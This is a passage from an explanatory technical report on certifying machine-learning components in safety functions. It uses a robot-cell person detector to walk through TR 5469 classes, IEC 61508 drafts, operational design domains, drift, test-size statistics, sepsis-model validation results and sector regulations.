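At levels A1 to C, the model must finish learning before use, and only level D allows it to learn in service. TR 5469 explains in its introduction that if the model keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what the developers tested. TR 5469 is not entirely consistent, because clause 8 calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses a self-changing system at levels A to C. Under the table's stricter rule, the team can collect new images and retrain the detector, but has to verify the new version before it controls the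 stop.

The detector can fall in several cells of the table. When it stops the arm, the network and the libraries it runs on are both at level A1. The libraries are in class I, and the network is in class II if the team can find suitable additional methods. If the detector only slows the arm before a sufficient conventional safeguard acts, the network is at level C. If it only counts visitors on an isolated computer, it is at level D, where even a class III model is acceptable. The photo sorter's developers can skip the classification.

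If the team cannot find suitable methods for the network at A1, it has to change the model or the design, because more documentation will not solve the problem. For example, it could have a laser scanner trigger the stop and use the detector for something less critical.

### Deriving acceptance criteria for class II

For a class II component, the developer has to work out what the missing evidence should be. TR 5469 organises this work around three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. These stages supplement the lifecycle by ensuring that the developer looks at the data and the training as well as the finished program.

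For each stage, the developer chooses the properties the component should have and breaks each property into topics. The developer then finds methods that address each topic and decides which results would be acceptable. An overall argument links these criteria to the tolerable risk, for instance through the ALARP test.

Annex B applies the procedure to a driverless truck that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras supply images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to each part of the scene. Other software builds a three-dimensional view from these distances, checks for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The network is at level A1 because it contributes to an automatic decision. Engineers can validate the rest of the chain with existing standards, without new methods.

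The annex lists properties such as robustness to disturbed images and the ability to cope with a warehouse unlike the one in the training data. It analyzes one of them, verifiability, for the output stage. The table summarizes that analysis and, for each question, adds an example of a problem with the person detector.

| Question | Possible problem with the person detector | Evidence for acceptance |
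|---|---|---|
| How does the team measure performance? | A good average hides half a second in which the detector loses sight of someone | Measures for pixels, images, sequences and the whole data set |
| How do these measures relate to existing standards? | A standard sets a response time for the whole sensor, but the team measures only image accuracy | Documents that trace each requirement to the network |
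| Is the verification process itself accurate? | The detector passes tests in poor light and tests with crouching people, but fails when both occur together | Test plans, statistical analysis, independent review and qualified tools |
| When is verification complete? | The team stops testing as soon as the results look good | Test plans and stopping criteria set in advance |

The truck's developers repeat this analysis for every other property. The annex concludes that the network is in class II because suitable methods are available for all the properties. It reaches the same conclusion about a camera network in a car, where the properties also include diversity and confidence. One sample criterion for the car network's training images is that two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10% as a check.

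These examples illustrate the work but do not show that it is sufficient. The truck table lists measures at four scales but gives no pass mark for any of them. The team still has to derive the pass marks from the risk analysis and show that its test scenes represent the real warehouse.

### The third edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new three-part technical specification, and the third edition of IEC 61508 are making its classification more binding. The third edition will replace the 2010 edition, which, as Braband and Schäbe point out, deals with AI mainly in a table of software techniques.

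In the third edition, the classes become "software technology classes". The draft scope of Part 1, published for comment in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard to class I algorithms and, "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", to class II. It does not include class III. According to a note, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A chip could therefore meet the hardware requirements of SIL 2 while running a class III network, but its certificate would not show whether that network detects people.

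The draft scope of Part 3, on software, is less clear. In the version BSI published, one sentence applies the standard to class I and lists classes II and III after a semicolon, with no indication of what applies to them. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions. Part 1 is more reliable because its rule for class II is explicit and agrees with TR 5469.

Even that rule comes from a draft, and the final wording may differ. In its summary of changes, IEC (2026) confirms that Part 1 clarifies its scope on AI, but does not repeat the rule. IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 1, Part 2 (hardware) and Part 3. It registered the final text of Part 4, which contains the definitions, on 1 June 2026. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. Until then, the second edition remains the published standard.

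TS 22440 is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 provides guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft.

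According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a development tool. Developers should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to its abstract from DIN, the German standards body.

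The two sets of documents therefore depend on each other. If the third edition is published first with the draft rule unchanged, it will cover class II only together with requirements that are not yet final. In the meantime, a company developing the person detector can use TR 5469 and the drafts to plan its evidence, but it cannot claim compliance by following them.

### Limits of the classification

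TR 5469 presents its table only as an example classification, so other standards may classify systems differently. The table also contains no numerical targets, and these can differ widely between systems with the same classification. In the earlier calculations, the detector was allowed to miss one person in 5,000 as the only stop for the robot cell, but only one approach in 400 million at the shared workstation, even though both detectors are at A1 and both could be in class II.

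The table arguably does not need numbers, but only if someone connects it to the risk analysis, which already supplies them. The table concerns the kind of evidence, and its footnotes require developers to apply existing risk reduction concepts, which include SILs. Braband and Schäbe's proposal to give the algorithm part of the budget for dangerous failures would make this connection. A developer who reports only "A1, class II" omits the permitted failure rate, which is what the user most needs to know.

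The third edition may help here because, according to IEC, it clarifies the difference between the required SIL and the "systematic capability" that a component achieves. Systematic capability is a measure of confidence, based on how the component was developed, that it is free of dangerous systematic faults. The draft scope from BSI states that applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL. For a learned detector, it is still difficult to determine which evidence would justify a given systematic capability.

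Choosing between classes II and III requires judgement. A component is in class II if additional methods can achieve "the necessary risk reduction", so its class depends partly on how much reduction the application needs. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in 5,000. It would need about 15,000 independent, representative approaches without a miss, which is large but feasible. For one in 400 million, it would need about 1.2 billion. Unless the team found another source of evidence, the same network might reasonably be in class II for the cell and class III for the workstation.

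This flexibility lets the classification keep up with new methods, and TR 5469 limits its statement about class III to what was known at publication. But the flexibility also gives developers an incentive to choose class II. The examples in Annex B assign that class after listing available methods, and a list is much easier to produce than proof that the methods work well enough. An assessor should therefore ask developers to justify the class they chose.

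Large language models are harder to classify. If a company used one to read technicians' messages and decide when the robot may restart, the model would be at A1, because a wrong decision could start the arm with someone inside the cell. The company probably did not choose the training data or train the model, so it has little evidence for the first two stages. Technicians can phrase a message in countless ways, which makes the range of inputs hard to define. If the supplier replaces the model remotely, a version that the company has not tested will control the restart. On this evidence, the model belongs in class III.

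Better tests could supply some of the missing evidence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an AI agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. The results could contribute to a safety analysis, although the framework is not a functional safety standard. For the restart decision, they would mainly provide evidence about the output stage, and the gaps in the evidence about data and training would remain.

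Another reply is to keep such models out of safety functions and use them only at level C or D, or as development tools at level B. The table supports this well at level D, where a language model that summarises maintenance reports on an isolated computer can be in class III, provided nobody relies on its summaries to keep people safe. The support is weaker at levels B and C, because the table gives no sufficient set of methods for class III there either.

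At level C, designers can reduce their dependence on the model. If a language model plans the order of the welds, a poor plan might swing the arm towards a walkway more often than expected. The designers could base the requirement for the conventional limit switch on the highest number of such swings the arm could physically make. A bad plan could then stop production repeatedly without raising the risk above the calculated limit. The designers would still need to show that the model cannot change the switch's limit or disable the switch.

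At level B, engineers can check what the tool produces. If a language model writes code for the robot's controller, they can review and test that code like any other, and the finished controller need not contain any AI. The third edition supports this approach with new requirements for confidence in development tools, which IEC lists among the main changes to Part 3. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 calls verification of a tool's output direct if it depends on no other software tool, and indirect if it does or if it takes place after integration into the system. An engineer who works through the generated code by hand verifies it directly. If the same language model also writes the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same error about when the arm has to stop.

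## When test results carry over from one setting to another

If 15,000 people walk into the robot cell during a test and the detector misses none of them, the result is evidence about how the detector performs in that cell, with its lamps, its camera and the clothes people wear there. It is evidence about the same detector in a second factory only to the extent that conditions there are similar. Conditions in the first cell can also change, for instance when the days get shorter and there is less daylight.

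### The operational design domain

The person detector's operational design domain (ODD) might be a fenced indoor cell with light above 200 lux, a camera three metres above the floor and adults in work clothes. A claim about the detector's miss rate holds only within these limits.

The team also uses the ODD to decide which data to collect. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated car whose ODD consists of straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction, parking lanes, pedestrians and parked vehicles of various types. The car may have to recognise each of these, so each is a candidate label for the training data.

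Operating limits protect people only if something stops the system when it goes outside them. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system meant for freeways in daylight and good weather. It might find its position by satellite and check for fog and rain with a camera, but if the camera check relies on machine learning, it will also make mistakes. In the robot cell, a light meter can enforce the 200 lux limit, but no simple device can tell whether everyone who enters is an adult in work clothes. For that, the company would need a locked door or a rule about who gets a key.

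### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a difference between the inputs a model receives and those it was trained on. The sources listed in the Bureau of Indian Standards text include seasonal changes, unforeseen inputs from operators, lighting that the training data did not include, and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. A bias voltage is a constant electrical offset, so the new sensor may produce different numbers for the same scene. In the robot cell, replacing a broken camera with a newer version could make every image slightly darker. The text also counts poorly chosen training data as a source of drift, in which case the mismatch exists from the first day.

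Better data and retraining can correct many of these problems. Where retraining is not feasible in service, the developer can build the model to estimate a correction from properties of the input, such as an image's overall brightness.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct output. In the text's example, a model uses a time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected light, to judge how close an operator may come to a machine. If someone makes the machine run faster, the sensor readings stay the same, but the old safety margin is now too small. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the machine originally takes 0.5 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the faster machine takes 0.8 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.28 metres, so a model that accepts a distance of one metre is no longer correct.

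The text defines concept drift as accompanied by a change in the distribution of the inputs, but the inputs in its example stay the same. The case in the example is more worrying for safety, because a drift detector that compares only the inputs with the training data would give no warning. Whoever changes the machine's speed therefore has to know that the model depends on that speed.

### Harm without a fault

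ISO 26262, the automotive functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a road vehicle that works as designed but is inadequate for a situation, or that people misuse in a foreseeable way. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light.

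Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical automated car driving past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car follows its lane too fast to brake in time. Every part works, but the car cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, and its designers never specified that parked vehicles may hide people. ISO 21448 calls the hidden pedestrian's presence a triggering condition because it turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

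Whether a problem counts as a fault or an insufficiency depends on the terminology used. A lack of crouching people in the training images is a fault in Egawa and Mariani's terms but an insufficiency under ISO 21448.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four groups according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in the table are for the person detector.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
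|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A technician stands upright in good light, and the detector finds her | The detector often misses people at dusk, and the team has measured this |
| **Unknown** | A visitor carries an umbrella; nobody has tested this, but the detector would find him | Steam from a new cleaning machine hides people, and nobody has thought of it |

Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They use analysis and testing to identify unknown scenarios, and can then make a known scenario harmless by changing the design, for example by adding a lamp that comes on at dusk. Nobody can list the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown, so developers can only estimate how often they occur by testing for a long time in realistic conditions.

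An analysis that looks only for malfunctions may miss such risks. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly concludes that a road is suitable, the feature may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. In their ISO 26262 analysis, they assign no automotive safety integrity level to unintended activation because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature, they find that severe injuries are possible and that a driver could normally, but not always, avoid them. They assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit and require several different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is within its ODD. The case shows how the first analysis can miss a risk, but it doesn't establish how large that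 risk is.

### How the mix of conditions changes the error rate

An AI system can have different error rates at two sites within the same operational design domain (ODD). The National Academies call a mismatch between training data and later data "distribution shift" and describe three causes. The training data may leave out part of the ODD, or they may come from simulations that differ from reality. A model may also do worse on cases that were rare in training, because training favours common ones, so its error rate rises at sites where those cases are more common.

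The last of these causes needs no change in the model or in any single condition. As an illustration, suppose the detector misses one person in 10,000 in daylight and one in 100 at dusk. If a share *s* of entries happens at dusk, the overall miss rate is:

**Miss rate = (1 − s) × 0.0001 + s × 0.01**

| Site | Entries at dusk | Misses in daylight | Misses at dusk | Total per entry | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
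| First factory | 1% | 0.000099 | 0.0001 | About 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
| Second factory | 30% | 0.00007 | 0.003 | About 0.0031 | SIL 2 |

The first factory just meets the limit of 0.0002 that applies when the detector is the only means of stopping the cell. The second factory uses an identical detector but exceeds that limit by a factor of about 15. The overall rate would leave the SIL 3 range if about 9% of entries occurred at dusk.

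The relevant figure is dusk's share of entries, which may differ from its share of working hours. If dusk makes up 1% of the working day but the conveyor tends to jam at the evening shift change, far more than 1% of entries may happen at dusk. Half of all misses at the first factory occur at dusk, so the average understates the risk to a technician who always enters at dusk.

A team that measures each condition separately can calculate the rate for a new site before installing anything, as in the table. This works only if the conditions labelled "dusk" are similar at both sites. If the second factory combines dusk with steam, neither of the measured rates applies.

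### How much testing supports a claim

The earlier figure of 15,000 entries without a miss follows from a short calculation. If the true probability of a miss is *p* and entries are independent of each other, the probability of *n* entries without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*). The team wants a test so long that a detector with miss rate *p* would have only a small chance, α, of passing it by luck. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to α and solving for *n* gives:

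**n ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ p**

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the amount of failure-free testing the team needs is roughly three divided by the failure rate it wants to claim.

| Use of the detector | Rate to demonstrate | Testing without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cell with a light curtain | 0.2 per entry | About 15 entries |
| Only stop for a robot cell | 0.0002 per entry | About 15,000 entries |
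| Workstation shared with people | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | About 120 million hours |

One workstation running 4,000 hours a year would take 30,000 years to reach 120 million hours, and 1,000 workstations would take 30 years. Pooling hours from many machines also requires them to be comparable. Braband and Schäbe state that all copies of a trained system must be similar and must operate in similar environments.

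The formula also explains why they require at least three million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. At 95% confidence, these figures correspond to failure rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 range, and 10⁻⁸ per hour, the lenient end of the SIL 4 range. The lenient end of SIL 1 would need only 300,000 hours, which is still 75 years for one workstation.

The team can get 15,000 entries into the robot cell only by staging them, because real entries happen about once every two years. Volunteers who walk in upright, one after another, would be poor substitutes for a technician who squeezes past the conveyor to free a bracket. The team has to reproduce the postures, clothing and lighting of real entries, but has few real examples to work from.

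A good detector can fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.0002, it has a 5% chance of going 15,000 entries without a miss. A detector with a tenth of that miss rate would pass about three times in four. The team can decide in advance to tolerate one miss, but it then needs about 24,000 entries to support the same claim.

Passing the test is also weak evidence about rare conditions. Only 1% of the test entries, or 150, are at dusk. A detector that misses one person in 100 at dusk would miss no one in those 150 entries about 22% of the time. On their own, 150 dusk entries without a miss support only the claim that the detector misses at most one person in 50 at dusk, which would be too weak to be useful at the second factory.

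### Why video frames are not separate trials

Images recorded in quick succession should not be counted as separate trials, because a detector that misses a person in one image will probably miss her in the next. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 15,000 images in just over eight minutes. If a technician takes ten seconds to cross the cell, she appears in 300 images with the same clothes, the same light and nearly the same posture. The 15,000 images may therefore contain only 50 crossings. If the detector misses none of them, the test supports a claim of at most about one miss in 17 crossings. Even separate crossings are not fully independent if the same three people make all of them on the same afternoon.

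Medical researchers have the same problem with models that score each patient repeatedly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model that produced a new score every 15 minutes. To calculate confidence intervals, the study resampled whole hospital visits instead of single scores and allowed for patients who came more than once. For the robot, the corresponding unit is one entry into the cell, because the safety function has to work once per entry.

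### Prior evidence and simulation

Careful engineering can provide confidence in a system alongside testing. Nolte and colleagues cite the vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, who describes this in Bayesian terms. Good specifications, reviews and analyses give engineers a strong prior belief that a system is safe, and tests then confirm or refute it. If earlier evidence justified as much confidence in the detector as 10,000 clean entries, the team would need only about 5,000 more to reach 15,000.

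The 10,000 is hard to justify. Results from the first factory cannot count in full at the second, where nearly all misses happen at dusk. The first test included 150 dusk entries, as many as the second factory would provide in 500 entries. By that measure, 15,000 entries at the first site are equivalent to about 500 at the second, even if dusk looks the same in both places.

Simulation can create conditions that are rare or dangerous in reality. A team can simulate thousands of dusk entries overnight, with people who crouch, crawl or carry boxes, without putting anyone near a moving arm. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, developers break down the overall acceptance criteria into measurable targets for classes of scenario, which they can pursue in simulation, on test tracks or on the road.

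Simulated entries count towards a miss rate only if the detector misses simulated people as often as real ones. The team can check this by staging real entries and recreating each one in the simulator. If the detector gives the same result in all 300 pairs, the team can be 95% confident that the results differ in less than about 1% of cases. That limit is still 50 times the miss rate the team wants to demonstrate. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. It also leaves out whatever its designers did not think of, such as the steam from the new cleaning machine.

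### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals have run far larger tests of how well results transfer than robot builders have. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not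 received antibiotics in time.

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Besides the new hospital, differences in method contributed to the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Dutta and colleagues later tested Epic's second model on a single group of 198,494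 hospital visits and obtained AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used.

A comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient visits between 2020 and mid-2022, gives better evidence that the setting itself matters. The first model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

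The 2021 result no longer describes Epic's current model, a second version released in 2022 that hospitals can adjust with their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently in the background at the same sites. The new model was better at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

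All four health systems had adjusted the model before using it, so the study supports local adjustment but cannot show how the model would perform without it. Even after adjustment, the sites needed different alert thresholds. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required alerting at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

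The study also shows how limiting an assessment to the ODD can make a result look better. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies to the remaining 70%, so the model gave a usable early warning in about 42% of all cases. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model, but a hospital has to protect the excluded patients in some other way.

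Differences can be just as large within one organisation. In the Boston-area hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They found no drift, but the study period ran from March to August and so did not include a full winter.

Some models perform well in new settings. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University's health system in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. A later review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong but says such results remain uncommon.

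### How much of the uncertainty comes from AI

Nolte and colleagues argue that engineers blame AI for many problems that come from the open environment. Developers cannot foresee everything a car will meet on public roads, whatever technology controls it. In the parked-vehicle example, the designers had not specified that people might stand in hidden areas. A car with radar and hand-written rules would drive past just as fast if its designers had also left this out.

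They regard a narrower set of problems as specific to AI: engineers cannot follow how a large model reaches its output, small changes in the input can change the output greatly, and safety depends on the labels and coverage of a data set. Their position paper, written by researchers from a German university and several transport and technology companies, does not measure how much each source contributes to the uncertainty.

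Epic's first model offers some support for their view. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and is among the simplest models that learn from data. Although it was not a deep neural network, it performed poorly with different patients and a different definition of sepsis. But it still learned its weights from data, so the example cannot show whether hand-written rules would have transferred better or worse.

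In the robot cell, the open environment affects both the light curtain and the learned detector. If nobody expects a technician to crawl, she may pass under the curtain's lowest beam. But an engineer can work out from the height of the beams who could get under them, and steam thick enough to block a beam stops the arm. Only testing can show how steam affects the detector, and the arm may keep moving. It therefore takes far more evidence to establish how the environment affects the detector than how it affects the light curtain.

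Learned models also have particular trouble detecting that something is new. The National Academies explain that a deep network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network may treat it as familiar. For example, a detector might classify a technician in a new kind of reflective suit as part of the machine, and still give a high confidence score.

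Like Braband and Schäbe, Nolte and colleagues want a hazard analysis that does not depend on the technology. In the parked-vehicle example, this analysis leads to a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. For the second factory, the same analysis would show that technicians often enter at dusk. The team could then collect images taken at dusk or install brighter lamps to make detection easier.

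## What different industries require

Suppose the maker of the person detector sells it to customers in five industries. All five could install the same learned parameters, but each would face different rules. A carmaker uses the detector to brake for pedestrians, and an aircraft manufacturer uses it to warn pilots of people on the runway. A medical supplier uses it to stop a motorised X-ray arm before it hits a patient, and a chemical plant uses it to shut off a pump when someone walks into the loading bay. The fifth customer is the builder of the welding robot.

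| Industry | Who sets the requirement | Grade | Can a learned component perform the safety function? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Vehicle regulators, with ISO standards as accepted practice | ASIL A to D | Yes, with a safety argument specific to AI | A public authority in Europe; the manufacturer itself in the US |
| Aircraft | Aviation authorities | Development assurance level A to E | No settled route; European proposals cover AI that assists or works with people | The aviation authority |
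| Medical devices | The FDA in the US; EU device law | Class I to III in the US | Yes, if the maker shows that the device is safe and effective for its intended use | The FDA; in the EU, an independent body for all but the lowest-risk devices |
| Industrial plant | The operator, under IEC 61511 and national law | SIL 1 to 4 | No explicit ban, but no established route | The operator, with an independent assessor |
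| Machinery | EU Machinery Regulation | SIL, or performance level a to e | Yes, but an independent body must assess it if its behaviour is "self-evolving" | That body, or otherwise usually the manufacturer |

### Cars

ISO 26262 grades hazardous events by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, analysts rate severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high), and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). They look up the ASIL in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Events with a lower sum get no ASIL and need only ordinary quality management.

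For example, the detector might report a pedestrian who isn't there and make the car brake hard on a motorway. If the analysts rate this hazard S3, E4 and C2, the sum is 9 and the function needs ASIL C. If the car drives itself and nobody is ready to take over, controllability becomes C3 and the requirement rises to ASIL D. Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher levels as drivers do less.

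Unlike the robot builder with the light curtain, the carmaker cannot lower the ASIL by pointing to a second sensor in the same car. It can account for that sensor later by dividing the requirement between independent parts. For instance, two independent ASIL B channels can together meet an ASIL D requirement.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds what ISO 26262 lacks for learned components, with separate clauses on deriving AI safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis, measures during operation, and the assurance argument that connects the evidence. A carmaker can therefore use a learned detector for a safety function if it can make that argument. But Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from finished system-level requirements and gives no specific method for tracing them to the model. It also leaves retraining during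 operation to "other requirements".

ISO plans to develop the 2024 document into a series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. ISO registered Part 2 as a new project on 7 October 2026, so carmakers will have to work with the 2024 document for some time.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities grade systems by the worst effect of a failure. If a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, the system needs development assurance level A, and the failure must be extremely improbable, usually less than once in a billion flight hours. For software at this level, developers must also show that their tests exercise every condition in the code's decisions. Like branch coverage, this coverage reveals little about a neural network.

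The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to fill this gap with ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. They planned to limit the first edition to models that finish learning before use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades AI by how much it takes over from people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 AI acts largely on its own. EASA's November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on AI covers the first two levels. The runway detector would be Level 1 if it only warned the pilots. If it aborted a landing by itself, it would probably be Level 3, which cannot be approved under the proposal.

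### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by the risk of their intended use, with Class III the highest. Most Class II devices reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence.

The class applies to the whole device, so it does not set a limit on how often the X-ray arm's detector may miss a patient's hand. The arm's supplier has to work out that limit in its own risk analysis.

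In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers their whole lifecycle. It recommends that makers describe the model and its training data, show how well it works for relevant groups of patients, address cybersecurity, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. The FDA can also approve some changes to the model in advance.

### Industrial plant

IEC 61511 applies the approach of IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. The plant's operator analyses the hazards and assigns a SIL to each safety function. An independent assessor checks the work and regulators inspect the site, but usually no authority approves each function before use. IEC 61511 refers makers of new safety devices to IEC 61508, so the loading-bay detector would depend on that standard's unfinished rules for AI.

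In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. They warn that such AI may be unreliable and may invent plausible but false information.

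The agencies are more open to smaller predictive models. Their list of possible uses includes a controller that runs a pre-trained model to maintain a known safe state. This is close to a safety function, but they don't assign it an integrity level. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. Problems can escalate before anyone notices, and operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

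CISA also tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a generator develops one fault a year and a model checks it daily. If the model catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 1% of days, it produces nearly four false alarms for each real fault. Operators who learn that most alarms are false may ignore a real one.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no test that a model must pass. The agencies note that current international AI standards are designed mainly for office and business IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

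### Machinery

Most of the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It does not grade safety functions itself, so manufacturers usually take the SIL or the similar "performance level" from technical standards.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they are sold. If the robot builder develops the detector as part of the robot, the body assesses only the self-evolving system, not the whole machine.

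The regulation also requires the manufacturer to keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space, and to ensure that people can correct it at any time. The machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For the welding robot, a fixed limit on the arm's reach could satisfy the first requirement whatever the network does.

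The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. The detector learned from examples, but its parameters do not change after installation. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy-style commentary, argues that the term covers behaviour learned at any time, including before sale. Another passage suggests a narrower meaning. According to IBF Solutions, which quotes it, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle. The detector may fall outside this narrower meaning because its behaviour is not intended to evolve after sale.

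The broader reading makes more practical sense for safety components. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows learning in service only where the AI cannot affect a safety function. If "self-evolving" meant only models that keep learning, the extra assessment would apply mainly to components that nobody should use for safety and would not cover the much more common fixed networks. But this is an argument about purpose, and a manufacturer should not rely on either reading without official guidance.

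Industry groups have asked for more time. *Joint industry position* calls for a delay of at least 24 months to the assessment rules for machine-learning safety components. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asks the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products, fully applies. The groups complained that the relevant standards would not be ready until late 2026, only weeks or months before manufacturers had to comply.

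### How the EU AI Act applies to products

The EU AI Act is a general law that adds to these sector rules. Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Whether the robot's detector meets the assessment condition can depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is also uncertain here.

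The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the first condition by redefining "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

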